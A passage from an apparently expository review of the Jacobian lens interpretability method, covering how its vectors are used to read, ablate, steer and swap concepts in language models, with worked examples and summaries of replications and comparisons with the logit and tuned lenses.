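J-lens vectors depend on the recipe, so it would be useful to know when two recipes yield the same J-space. Gurnee and colleagues propose comparing how well each approximates a model's real activations. If $d_{\mathcal F}(x)$ is the distance from activation $x$ to the nearest point of J-space $\mathcal F$, the distance between two J-spaces is

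$$\Delta(\mathcal F, \mathcal G) = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x\big[(d_{\mathcal F}(x) - d_{\mathcal G}(x))^2\big]}$$

If we compare two J-spaces by the size of the remainders they leave, they can be close even if they have no vector in common. This is a weak notion of sameness, though, because they could capture different parts of every activation and still leave equally large remainders.

### Writing with J-lens vectors

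Interventions use the same vectors to change an activation while the model is running. The simplest is steering, which adds a multiple of the J-lens vector $v$ to the activation $h$. The earlier experiment with "lightning" was of this kind. Ablation removes whatever the activation has along $v$:

$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{v^\top h}{v^\top v}\, v$$

Suppose the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" are (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation is (2.3, 0.4, 5). Ablating "spider" leaves (0, 0.4, 5). The score for "spider" falls from 2.3 to 0, but the score for "ant" also falls, from 1.7 to 0.32, because the two vectors overlap. Real J-lens vectors for related words can overlap too, so ablating one word may also suppress the others.

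To suppress the J-space as a whole, Gurnee and colleagues take the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position and remove the activation's component along each. They leave out the vectors for the ten tokens the model was most likely to output, because removing those components might only prevent the model from saying the answer, which would show nothing about how the model reached it.

The coordinate swap exchanges two concepts. Put the J-lens vectors for the source and target tokens side by side in a matrix $V = [v_s\; v_t]$. The coordinates $c$ say how much of each vector the activation contains, and the swap exchanges them:

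$$c = V^{+} h, \qquad h_{\text{patched}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$, and the pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ finds the combination of the two vectors that is closest to $h$. The swap uses the pseudoinverse because inner products would count the overlap between the vectors twice. In the example, "ant" has an inner-product score of 1.7, but 1.2 of that comes from its overlap with "spider". The pseudoinverse gives coordinates of 2 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant", and swapping them changes the activation to (1.7, 1.6, 5). The third entry stays at 5 because both vectors are zero there.

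Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby" at all token positions, the model answered "Rugby". Nanda expects errors in the J-lens vectors to harm such interventions more than readouts. If a vector only roughly matches the model's own direction for a concept, ablation will leave some of the concept behind, and steering will add something unrelated. A failed intervention is therefore weaker evidence against a readout than a successful one is for it.

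### Reading weights instead of activations

An averaged map from the middle of a model to its output can be applied to any vector of the right length, including vectors from the model's weights, which are learned in training and, unlike activations, don't change with the prompt. *DV-Lens* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to examine how each part of a weight matrix affects the output.

A weight matrix $W$ with columns $w_1, w_2, \dots$ turns its inputs $f_1, f_2, \dots$ into the sum $f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \cdots$. Each column is thus a vector that the matrix writes whenever the corresponding input is active. Cui and colleagues compute an average Jacobian $\bar J$ from the output of the matrix to the final normalised vector, and read all the columns at once:

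$$R = W_U\, \bar J\, W$$

Column $i$ of $R$ gives how much each token's logit would change, on average, if input $i$ rose by one unit. The column's contribution on a particular prompt also depends on how active the input is and on its sign. A negative input reverses the list, so the bottom of the list matters as much as the top.

Some columns are easy to read. One column in Mistral-7B had "terrain", "slope" and "landscape" at the top and "Grade", "grade" and "grades" at the bottom. Another had "&", "display" and "entertainment" at the top, which suggests no obvious function. Cui and colleagues chose these columns as illustrations, so we can't infer from them what proportion of columns make sense.

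To test the predictions, Cui and colleagues made small changes along weight columns in 720 cases from nine models and recorded how the logits changed. The predicted direction of change was right for 98.0 per cent of tokens, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The predictions were less accurate about which tokens would change most. Of the 32 tokens predicted to rise most and the 32 predicted to fall most, 40.7 per cent were among the actual top 32 in the same direction. This overlap rose from 21.4 per cent in the earliest layers tested to 67.2 per cent in the latest. Cui and colleagues present the test as a check on the equation for a single prompt, so it supports the use of slopes more than the averaging. It also suggests some caution about the exact order of a readout, particularly in early layers.

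They then edited the weights to change the model's answers to factual questions. For each answer, they found the direction that favours its tokens over those of the other answers. They removed this direction from selected columns, added it, or replaced it with the direction for another answer. They counted only cases in which the unedited model had answered correctly. At the most effective edit sizes, removal succeeded in 61 of 66 cases, addition in 28 and replacement in 23. Replacement is a better test than removal because the model has to give a particular new answer, whereas an edit to 5 per cent of the columns might remove an answer by damaging the model in general.

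## What does averaging over many prompts keep, and what does it remove?

Gurnee and colleagues average over prompts to keep the model's general disposition to voice a concept and cancel the use it makes of the concept in any one prompt. An invented example with two directions shows how this works. Strengthening a direction for dishonesty raises the score of the word "lie" with a slope of 2 in every context. A direction for "this claim is false" affects the score of "yes", but the effect depends on the question. If the prompt asks whether the claim is a lie, the slope is 3. If it asks whether the claim is true, the slope is −3. Suppose both questions are equally common. With one row for "lie" and one for "yes", the two Jacobians and their average are

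$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{average} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The larger effect averages to zero because it is inconsistent, while the smaller one is unchanged. With real samples the cancellation is only approximate. If the sign varies at random over 1,000 prompts, the average of the inconsistent effect will typically be about 0.1 away from zero.

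The averaged map is applied to an activation from one prompt, so the readout still differs between prompts. Suppose a prompt that asks whether a claim is a lie produces the activation (1, 2). That prompt's own Jacobian gives 2 for "lie" and 6 for "yes", while the averaged map gives 2 and 0. If another prompt produces the activation (0, 2), the averaged map gives 0 for both words.

### Why not use each prompt's own Jacobian?

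A map for a single prompt can be far more accurate for that prompt than an averaged map. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) makes such a map almost exact by holding the nonlinear parts of the model constant at the values they take on one input. For example, many models use the function $x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(x)$. At $x = 2$, the sigmoid is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The ordinary slope there is 1.09, and multiplying it by 2 gives 2.18, which is wrong. If the sigmoid is held at 0.88, the slope is also 0.88, and multiplying it by 2 gives the correct output.

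Golden did the same for normalisation and the attention weights. The resulting matrices, one per input token, reproduced the final vector of several open models with a relative error of around one in a million. But each set of matrices holds only for the exact input for which Golden computed it.

This much accuracy would be a drawback in a lens. An exact map would reproduce the model's final output from every layer, so on the spider prompt it would always give "8". The tuned lens has a similar fault. A prompt's own Jacobian also depends on everything the later layers do with that prompt, so a word in the readout could come from the map instead of the activation. With a fixed map, everything specific to the prompt has to come from the activation. Gurnee and colleagues describe the choice as trading exactness on any one prompt for a single map that does not depend on context.

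*How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) compares reading the activations with the averaged map and with the prompt's own Jacobian. It uses six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept. The table gives the median of the best rank that the known concept reached, where lower is better. Each cell lists the averaged map first.

| | Qwen-2.5 7B | OLMo-2 7B | Llama-3.2 3B |
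|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step facts | 5 / 45 | 15 / 74 | 16 / 18 |
| Multilingual | 6 / 53 | 9 / 89 | 3 / 23 |
| Typos | 65.5 / 194.5 | 14.5 / 353 | 2 / 98.5 |
| Arithmetic | 35 / 1 | 7 / 1 | 7 / 3 |
| Poetry | 1.5 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Association | 2,658 / 2,502.5 | 1,461.5 / 2,247.5 | 114.5 / 980.5 |

The averaged map was better than the prompt's own Jacobian for identifying the intermediate step on facts, multilingual prompts and typos in all three models, often by a wide margin. Mackey and colleagues suggest that the context in a prompt's own Jacobian adds noise. However, the prompt's own Jacobian came closer to the model's output in every model.

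Averaging helps with many kinds of intermediate step, but on arithmetic the prompt's own Jacobian did better. The effect of an intermediate number may depend so much on the operation still to come that an average over ordinary text loses it. A map computed on an arithmetic prompt may also rank numbers in general more highly, which would give any intermediate number a good chance of ranking high at some layer. If we count only the cases in which the concept ranked first, and weight each set of prompts equally, the prompt's own Jacobian did better than the average in Qwen (30 per cent against 20) and OLMo (29 against 20), but worse in Llama (24 against 31).

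### Which effects survive the average

Ostrow and colleagues used dynamical systems theory to determine what kind of direction an averaged Jacobian picks out. In that field, Lyapunov exponents measure how fast a small disturbance grows or dies away. In a language model, a disturbance travels through the layers and along the text.

They begin with a simplified model. Let $K_{c,\tau}$ be the Jacobian in context $c$ (a prompt and a position in it) for an effect that arrives $\tau$ tokens later. They suppose that it splits into two parts:

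$$K_{c,\tau} = \underbrace{\sum_i e^{T\chi_i + \tau\gamma_i}\, u_i v_i^\top}_{\text{shared modes}} \;+\; \underbrace{R_{c,\tau}}_{\text{context-specific modes}}$$

A mode maps one direction $v_i$ to another, $u_i$. Its strength changes at a rate $\chi_i$ over the $T$ remaining layers and at a rate $\gamma_i$ with each further token. The rate $\gamma_i$ can be a complex number, so an effect can oscillate along the text as well as fade.

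The average over later tokens preserves steady effects and shrinks those that fade or change sign. Over four tokens, an effect that stays at 1 averages 1, one that starts at 1 and halves with each token averages 0.47, and one that alternates between 1 and −1 averages 0. This might explain why the lens showed "orange" in the middle of the word "crookedly" when Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a painting. The average should preserve a concept that the model holds throughout a passage and mostly remove grammatical information that changes from word to word.

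Averaging over contexts then shrinks the context-specific part. How much remains depends on the overlap between the responses to the same disturbance in two unrelated contexts. If the context-specific part is no stronger than the strongest shared mode, the remainder is at most $\sqrt{\eta}$ times as strong as that mode, where $\eta$ is an upper bound on the overlap as a fraction of the context-specific part's average squared strength. For example, if $\eta$ is 1 per cent, the remainder is at most a tenth as strong as that mode.

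Real models need not have modes that are exactly the same in every context, so Ostrow and colleagues also give a version without that assumption. For a direction $v$ of length 1, let $G_c$ be the average of $K_{c,\tau}$ over the later tokens, and let $J$ be the average of $G_c$ over contexts. They define

$$a(v) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\|K_{c,\tau}v\|, \qquad \rho_\tau(v) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_c\|G_c v\|}{\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\|K_{c,\tau}v\|}, \qquad \rho_c(v) = \frac{\|Jv\|}{\mathbb{E}_c\|G_c v\|}$$

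The magnitude $a$ is the average size of the effect. The lag coherence $\rho_\tau$ is the fraction that survives averaging over later tokens, and the context coherence $\rho_c$ is the fraction of the rest that survives averaging over contexts. When we multiply the three, the denominators cancel and leave $\|Jv\|$. The top singular value of a matrix is the most by which it can stretch a vector of length 1, so

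$$\sigma_1(J) = \max_{\|v\|=1}\; a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

The averaged map therefore most amplifies the direction with the largest product of magnitude and the two coherences. Each later direction has the largest product among directions at right angles to all the earlier ones.

This is an identity, so it holds for any model. We can illustrate what it implies with invented effects, each a single number that stays the same over later tokens, so $\rho_\tau = 1$.

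| Effect | $a$ | $\rho_c$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in every context | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 in half of contexts, −3 in the other half | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 in three quarters of contexts, −4 in the rest | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 20 in a tenth of contexts, 0 in the rest | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Averaging is good at removing effects that conflict, but the effects that remain may be rare. An effect that occurs in only a tenth of contexts gets a perfect coherence score, because nothing cancels it. In the average, it looks the same as a modest effect that occurs everywhere, although only the latter is a standing disposition. This could happen in practice, since Gurnee and colleagues note that the Jacobians they average are sometimes heavy-tailed, meaning that a few are much larger than the rest.

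The J-lens vectors for individual words are mixtures of these amplified directions. If $w_q$ is the unembedding row for token $q$, written as a column, and $\sigma_i$, $u_i$ and $v_i$ are now the singular values of $J$ with their output and input directions, the J-lens vector is

$$J^\top w_q = \sum_i \sigma_i\, (u_i^\top w_q)\, v_i$$

A direction contributes a lot to a word's vector if the averaged map amplifies it strongly and its effect on the final layer points towards that word.

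### Strong effects and large activations

None of the three factors measures how much activations vary along a direction. Ostrow and colleagues prove this with a two-dimensional example. The Jacobian always passes the first direction through with strength $s$. It passes the second through with strength $s$ or $-s$, and the sign varies at random between contexts and flips at every token, so the average keeps only the first direction.

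Now suppose that activations have a variance of 0.01 along the first direction and 1 along the second. The direction that the lens keeps explains about 1 per cent of the variance. If we swap the two variances, it explains about 99 per cent, even though the Jacobians are the same. The share of variance that the lens captures therefore can't be calculated from its singular values alone. In Claude, the J-space accounts for no more than a tenth of the variance at any layer. That figure doesn't by itself count against the lens, since a small part of an activation can have large and consistent effects.

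### Tests of the coherence theory

Ostrow and colleagues fitted lenses to four open models (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B) on 512 Wikipedia articles. They took the 50 directions that each averaged map amplifies most and measured the three factors on other text (news, dialogues, poems, contract clauses and recipes). They compared these with random directions and with directions from three standard methods, including principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, and slow feature analysis, which finds those along which activations change least from token to token.

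All three factors declined steadily from the first J-lens direction to the fiftieth. The other methods gave much less orderly results. J-lens directions were more coherent than random ones in every model, but they did not always have the largest effects. In Qwen3-14B, the principal components had equally large effects after the fifth direction.

The identity guarantees that the product of the factors declines on the articles used for fitting. The experiment shows that the ordering also carries over to other kinds of text, and that each factor declines separately. This supports the idea that some directions have similar effects in very different contexts. It doesn't show that these directions correspond to concepts, and the tests covered only one layer per model and one source of fitting text.

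A second set of tests used an artificial task with a known right answer. The task used a hidden Markov model, which produces visible symbols from hidden states that change partly at random. This model had three hidden states, each like a pointer on a dial with eight places. At each step, a pointer either moves on at its usual speed, with a little jitter, or jumps to a random place. The symbols reveal the pointers only a fifth of the time, so predicting the next symbol requires memory. Ostrow and colleagues derived the ideal predictor, called a Bayes filter, and calculated the three factors from it. They then trained small two-layer transformers, the type of network behind language models, on the same task.

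In the first experiment, the three pointers kept to their usual movement 80, 90 or 95 per cent of the time and jumped otherwise. A pointer that rarely jumps stays predictable for longer, so knowing its place has a larger total effect on later predictions. The theory gives magnitudes of 0.82, 1.23 and 1.50 respectively, and the lens ranked them in this order in all eight training runs.

In the second experiment, the pointers moved zero, two or four places per step. Knowing a moving pointer's place makes a different symbol more likely at each step, and the theory predicts lag coherences of 1, 0.35 and 0.24 for the three speeds. The results followed the predicted order in every run at the first layer tested and in all but one run at the second.

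The third experiment tested the effect of context and closely matches the "yes" example. Each pointer had only two places, and a separate key indicated whether the next symbol would show the true place or the opposite one. The key reversed one pointer's symbol half the time, so the same symbol implied one place in half of the contexts and the opposite place in the rest. It never reversed another pointer's symbol. The lens again ranked the pointers in the predicted order, but the results were noisier. Context coherence for the pointer with the unreliable symbol was much higher in the transformer than in the ideal predictor, where it is zero. For the more reliable pointers, it was lower than predicted.

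Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may tend to process information in ways that don't depend on context. If so, averaging would suit them better than expected, but the theory would also have been least accurate about the factor that matters most for separating dispositions from prompt-specific effects.

They also predicted how persistent a stationary pointer must be for the lens to rank it above a moving one. The prediction was exact for the ideal predictor. Across 220 trained transformers, the measured threshold was within about 0.07 of the predicted one.

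### An average that resembles none of its parts

Besides giving slopes that are wrong for every prompt, averaging can erase the differences between directions. Suppose half of the Jacobians stretch the first direction by 9 and the second by 1, and the other half do the reverse:

$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 9 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

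Each Jacobian responds much more strongly to one direction than to others, but their average responds equally to all directions. Ostrow and colleagues prove the same for larger matrices. If the Jacobians all have the same steeply declining singular values, with randomly assigned directions, the singular values of their average become equal as the number of Jacobians grows.

They looked for this in their four open models, using 768 Jacobians per model from 16 datasets that included Wikipedia in six languages, computer code, poems and recipes. When they plotted the Jacobians by their 100 largest singular values, the average lay away from the individual ones. Averaging always weakens conflicting effects, so some difference is inevitable, and the plot doesn't measure whether that difference makes the readouts worse. The comparison by Mackey and colleagues is more direct evidence on this, and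 in it the averaged map often gave better readouts than the prompt's own Jacobian. An average can be good for naming what an activation contains even if it is a poor model of what happens on any one prompt, but it would be a mistake to treat $J_\ell$ as a description of what the later layers typically do.

### Is the average a regression slope?

A rival account holds that the averaged Jacobian is, approximately, the best linear predictor of the model's future final-layer vectors. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, base it on a result in statistics known as Stein's lemma. They write the average of the present and later final-layer vectors as a function $f(h)$ of an activation $h$, which has mean $\mu$, covariance $\Sigma$ and probability density $p$. Ordinary least-squares regression of $f(h)$ on $h$ gives the slope

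$$W^* = \text{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\Sigma^{-1}$$

To relate this to the average Jacobian, integrate by parts. If $f(h)p(h)$ vanishes for very large $h$,

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \int J_f(h)\,p(h)\,dh = -\int f(h)\,\nabla p(h)^\top dh = -\mathbb{E}\big[f(h)\,s(h)^\top\big]$$

where $s(h) = \nabla \log p(h)$. For a Gaussian distribution, $s(h) = -\Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)$, and substituting this gives

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(h)(h-\mu)^\top\big]\Sigma^{-1} = W^*$$

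So for Gaussian activations the average of the local slopes equals the slope of the best straight-line fit to all the data. For any other distribution, $s(h)$ has an extra term $r(h)$, and the two slopes differ by

$$W^* - \mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(h) - \mathbb{E}[f(h)])\,r(h)^\top\big]$$

We can check this with $f(h) = h^3$, whose slope is $3h^2$. If $h$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average slope and the regression slope are both 3. Extreme values are more common in a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance. The average slope is still 3, but the regression slope is 6 because extreme values strongly influence a regression.

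Ostrow and colleagues object that the activations of language models are far from Gaussian, with heavy tails and a few activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues anticipate the problem and estimate the resulting bias in the model Qwen3-8B. They find that both this bias and the error from approximating a curved function by a straight line are largest in the early layers and shrink towards the output. They offer this as the reason the J-lens fails in early layers.

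This explanation is plausible, and it bears on whether the early layers contain little that the model could say or the lens merely fails to detect it, a question Gurnee and colleagues leave open. But the evidence for it is weak, because Yan and colleagues add an error in predicted vectors to a difference between matrices, and it is hard to say what the total measures.

A different difficulty would remain even if activations were perfectly Gaussian. Yan and colleagues treat the model's later output as a function of one activation alone, but it also depends on activations at other positions. Here is a simple case, in which every quantity is a single number. Let the output be $y = h + 2c$, where $h$ is the activation we are reading and $c$ is an activation elsewhere in the text. Texts in which $h$ is higher by 1 tend to have $c$ higher by 0.5. Backpropagation changes $h$ and leaves $c$ alone,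 so it gives a slope of 1. A regression of $y$ on $h$ gives

$$1 + 2 \times 0.5 = 2$$

because it credits $h$ with the effect of whatever usually accompanies it. Stein's lemma isn't wrong here. If we define $f(h)$ as the average output for a given $h$, then $f(h) = 2h$ and its slope is indeed 2. But the Jacobian lens doesn't average the slopes of that function.

Such correlations are common in text. A passage that mentions webs is likely to mention legs or flies as well, so the slope from a regression on the activation at "webs" would include some of their influence. The account by Yan and colleagues therefore describes the averaged Jacobian well only if the other things that affect the output are unrelated to the activation, or matter little. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the J-lens predicted the model's next token less well than the tuned lens and, through most of the network, even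 the uncorrected logit lens, which fits badly with the idea of a best predictor. That isn't decisive, since the J-lens leaves out the constant term of a regression and averages over later tokens. Still, it seems better to regard the averaged Jacobian as an average causal effect that is sometimes close to a regression slope.

### Real effects that the average loses

Averaging cancels more than noise. Activations occupy only a small part of the space of possible vectors, and Mackey and colleagues examined how averaging affects that part. They estimated the directions in which each activation would move if the input tokens changed slightly. They then kept only the slopes along those directions and measured how much of them survived averaging, relative to the full Jacobian. This relative coherence fell from 0.88 at layer 12 to 0.13 at layer 24 in Qwen-2.5 7B, and from 0.66 at layer 4 to 0.13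 at layer 24 in Llama-3.2 3B. It declined less in OLMo-2 7B, ending at 0.46.

These numbers partly reflect differences in the directions from prompt to prompt, which would lower the figure even if the model's response never changed. But a lens that averaged only these slopes also did worse than the ordinary J-lens in Llama, putting the known concept among its top ten tokens 37 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent. Much of what the ordinary average keeps therefore concerns changes to an activation that would rarely occur in practice.

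Gurnee and colleagues report that some readouts make no sense to them even in the middle layers, where the lens usually works best. They don't know whether this comes from noise in the averaging, from concepts that have no single-token name, or from real content they failed to recognise.

Readers are less likely to notice a missing word than a meaningless one. In the invented example, the direction for "this claim is false" determines whether the model answers "yes" or "no", but its average effect on "yes" is zero. It can still appear in the readout if it also makes some word, such as "false", consistently more likely. A direction that only changes how the model handles other information, without consistently favouring any word, would not appear in the list, however much the answer depended on it. Ostrow and colleagues suggest looking for such effects by searching for the directions with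 the lowest coherence across contexts.

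## Does the readout name the steps a model is really computing?

A direction can affect a model's answer without putting any word in the lens's list. The list can also include a word that the model isn't using to reach its answer. On the prompt about the animal that spins webs, for example, "spider" might rank highly just because webs and spiders go together, while the model reaches "8" some other way. A lens therefore has to be tested both on whether the right word appears in the list and on whether changing the activation along that word's direction changes the answer in the way the word implies.

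### Does the right word appear?

Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts that require the model to work out a known intermediate concept, a single-token word that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. For each prompt, they chose one token position and read the activation there at every layer. A concept counts as recovered at $k$ if it is among the top $k$ tokens at any layer, and pass@k is the share of concepts recovered. If four concepts had best ranks of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, pass@1 would be 25 per cent, pass@10 would be 50 per cent and pass@100 would be 75 per cent.

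To get a single number, they plot pass@k against $\log k$ and take the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1. If $K$ is the largest $k$ in the plot and $r_i$ is the best rank of concept $i$ out of $n$, then, treating $k$ as continuous,

$$\text{area} = \frac{1}{\log K}\int_{1}^{K} \text{pass@}k \;\frac{dk}{k} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{\log r_i}{\log K}\right)$$

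With $K = 1{,}000$, the four concepts contribute 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, so the area is 0.5. Moving a concept from rank 100 to rank 10 raises the score as much as moving it from rank 10 to rank 1.

The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was large for multilingual prompts, arithmetic, poetry and typos, but modest for multi-step facts and association. The tuned lens scored lowest and recovered almost nothing on poetry and association, where the chosen position is a line break or a full stop and the next token reveals little about what the model is computing.

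The earlier question with the answer "red" shows how a small margin can arise. The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea". (Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth.) Because pass@k counts a success at any layer, both lenses succeed on "Mars". Nanda notes that intermediate concepts probably persist into late layers, where the logit lens works well, so the measure may understate how much earlier the J-lens can find them. The two lenses rarely agreed on the top token between about layers 38 and 58, and this is where the J-lens most often found concepts that the logit lens missed.

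### Predicting the output is a different task

The J-lens came last at predicting the next token. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as "a feature rather than a defect", because the directions that best predict an output need not be the ones that produce it. This is a fair defence of the lens, but poor prediction isn't evidence in the lens's favour, since a lens that produced random words would also predict badly.

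The defence is relevant to a failed replication with GPT-2 small. An independent researcher compared the J-lens with the logit lens on 60 held-out prompts. On one of two measures, the median rank of the model's own next token, the J-lens did worse at all 11 layers. Its median ranks were in the thousands in the early layers, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43. Fitting the J-lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 made almost no difference.

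The other measure was the log-probability of tokens one to five positions ahead, read at layer 9. The J-lens was worse by 8 to 9 nats at every distance, so it typically gave those tokens a probability 3,000 to 8,000 times lower. On GPT-2 medium, the gap widened from 5.0 nats at the first position to 7.3 at the fifth.

The argument about next-token prediction accounts for the first of these results but not the second. The J-lens averages effects on later tokens, so it should improve relative to the logit lens for tokens further ahead. Part of the explanation may be that ordinary text consists largely of words such as "the" and "of", which depend more on grammar than on lasting content.

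The replication also showed that common words can easily distort such comparisons. When the researcher kept only the largest 1 per cent of entries in the J-lens matrices, the J-lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But this version produced only nine different top tokens across all 60 prompts, and its lists contained nothing but filler such as commas. Neither measure looked for an intermediate concept, so the replication doesn't settle whether the J-lens can recover one from GPT-2. The logit lens is also a particularly strong baseline on that model.

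### Results on open models

*JLence* suggests that whether the J-lens or the logit lens better predicts a model's output depends partly on the model's size. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit lens's top token matched the model's prediction at least as often as the J-lens's did. In the 7B model the J-lens led, matching 10.7 per cent of the time at layer 19, compared with 2.7 per cent for the logit lens. It also led through the middle of Gemma-2-9b. So the J-lens is not always the worst predictor, at least when we count top-token matches instead of comparing whole distributions.

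The same project read four small models on a prompt asking for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, "Paris" was among the J-lens's top five tokens by layers 7 to 13, but the logit lens showed little sign of it until about layer 22. In Gemma-2-9b, the J-lens ranked "Paris" first by layer 25, six layers before the logit lens did. The appearance of "France" is better evidence of an intermediate step, because "Paris" is the answer and a model could associate it with the Eiffel Tower without first identifying the country. "France" ranked first at layer 6 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and stayed close behind "Paris" in Gemma.

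Nanda and two collaborators built new versions of the six sets for Qwen 3.6 27B. The multilingual and typo results replicated, both for reading concepts and for changing them. Scores on association were poor, but the test accepted only one correct word. When they read individual examples, they found relevant words ranked well above others. They count this as a success, although a judgement made after looking at the examples is weaker evidence than a score. Mackey and colleagues also got poor results on association in two 7B models. The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate in Nanda's work, either because of experimental error or because the model was less capable.

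The J-lens is a linear approximation, so it may miss concepts that a more flexible readout could recover. Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues (2026) test this in *iLens* by running an activation through the model's remaining layers. They block attention between token positions so everything in the readout comes from the chosen activation. They also weaken the updates in roughly the last fifth of the layers, where models shift towards predicting the next token.

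They compared this method with the J-lens, the logit lens and other readouts on five text tasks and 18 open models. They measured pass@10 at every layer and averaged it over the model's depth, rather than counting a success at any layer, so earlier recovery scores higher. Their method had the highest average on most models. They left out the tuned lens, partly because of its results in the comparison by Gurnee and colleagues.

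These results suggest that the J-lens misses some recoverable concepts. However, the remaining layers can derive new concepts. An activation that contains only "spider" at layer 20 might yield "eight" after ten more layers of processing, and the method would count "eight" as recoverable at layer 20. The J-lens is less prone to this error because it uses the effects of very small changes. A method can therefore have a higher pass@10 and still give a worse account of what the model has computed so far.

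### Does the model use the direction?

In the spider experiment, Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" at every token position, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's top answer changed from "8" to "6". Neither "ant" nor "6" was in the prompt. Damage to the activation could have made "8" less likely, but it probably would not have led the model to the correct number for ants.

Gurnee and colleagues obtained similar results on less factual tasks:

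- **Rhyme.** Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model continued "Prepared to face the coming fight." Swapping "fight" for "light" at every token position changed the ending to "morning light".
- **Translation.** The model answered a question in Chinese about the opposite of "small", and the lens showed the English word "big". Swapping "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer to the character for "long".
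- **Choice.** The model had to repeat its last choice, A, if the outcome had made it happy, and switch to B if it had made it sad. The lens showed words for repeating or switching, and exchanging them reversed the choice in both directions.

In the rhyme experiment, the swap changed a word before the rhyme, from "coming" to "morning". A simple push towards saying "light" would not explain this. Nanda finds the choice experiment especially convincing and has no good alternative explanation for it. The translation result is easier to explain in other ways. The directions for an English word and its Chinese equivalent may overlap, so swapping one could partly swap the other.

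Gurnee and colleagues measured how often such swaps work on 50 factual prompts that require two steps. They replaced the true intermediate concept with a random one from the same category and counted the swap as a success if the answer implied by the new concept became the model's top output. Swaps succeeded on 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

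Every lens supplies a direction for each token, so the same test works for all of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the logit and tuned lenses as mainly tools for reading, with little use for interventions. Swaps along their directions changed answers in the Claude models, but substantially less often than swaps along J-lens directions. On multi-step facts, removing a J-lens direction changed the model's output distribution about twice as much as removing a logit-lens or tuned-lens direction.

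### Could a swap carry the answer with it?

A successful swap has a less interesting explanation. The J-lens vector for "spider" might contain a little of "8", and the vector for "ant" a little of "6". In an invented example, the third number in an activation favours "8" and the fourth favours "6". The two vectors are

$$v_{\text{spider}} = (1, 0, 0.3, 0), \qquad v_{\text{ant}} = (0, 1, 0, 0.3)$$

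The swap changes an activation of $2v_{\text{spider}}$, or (2, 0, 0.6, 0), to (0, 2, 0, 0.6). This replaces the part favouring "8" with a part favouring "6", although the model has not looked up how many legs an ant has.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether swapping the intermediate concept worked only through a hidden piece of the answer. If it did, swapping the answers directly should take effect at the same depth. In the successful trials with Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17 per cent earlier than the answer swap, which indicates that the model uses the intermediate concept before it has computed the answer.

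Another check uses the expression "(4+17)*2+7", which requires computing 21, then 42, then 49. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced 42 with 63 in Sonnet 4.5, the top answer became 70, which is 63 + 7. When they replaced 21 with 63, it became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. If the direction for "63" merely promoted a fixed answer, both replacements should have favoured the same one. Instead, the model evidently applied the remaining steps to the substituted number.

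They also located these steps in Opus 4.5 without using the J-lens. For each intermediate result, they averaged activations over prompts in which it had a different value, subtracted the average for its true value, and added the difference at a single layer. Replacing 21 changed the answer at about layer 71, replacing 42 at about layer 79, and replacing 49 only in the last few layers. The J-lens ranked the three numbers first at these same depths, so the order in the readout is unlikely to be an artefact of the J-lens's averaged map.

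The evidence is less clear in other models. Nanda suggests that a model completing "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is" might compute a general direction for Frenchness and, in parallel, a direction for "capital city", then add them to get "Paris". It would then never identify France as a separate step. If so, swapping "France" and swapping "Paris" should work about equally well at the same depth. The timing result is evidence against this explanation in Claude. But on the prompts in Nanda's replication with Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer always worked at least as well as swapping the intermediate. Nanda thinks the facts were too easy and the pairs too closely related. If so, swap experiments need questions whose answers the model cannot reach by adding directions in this way.

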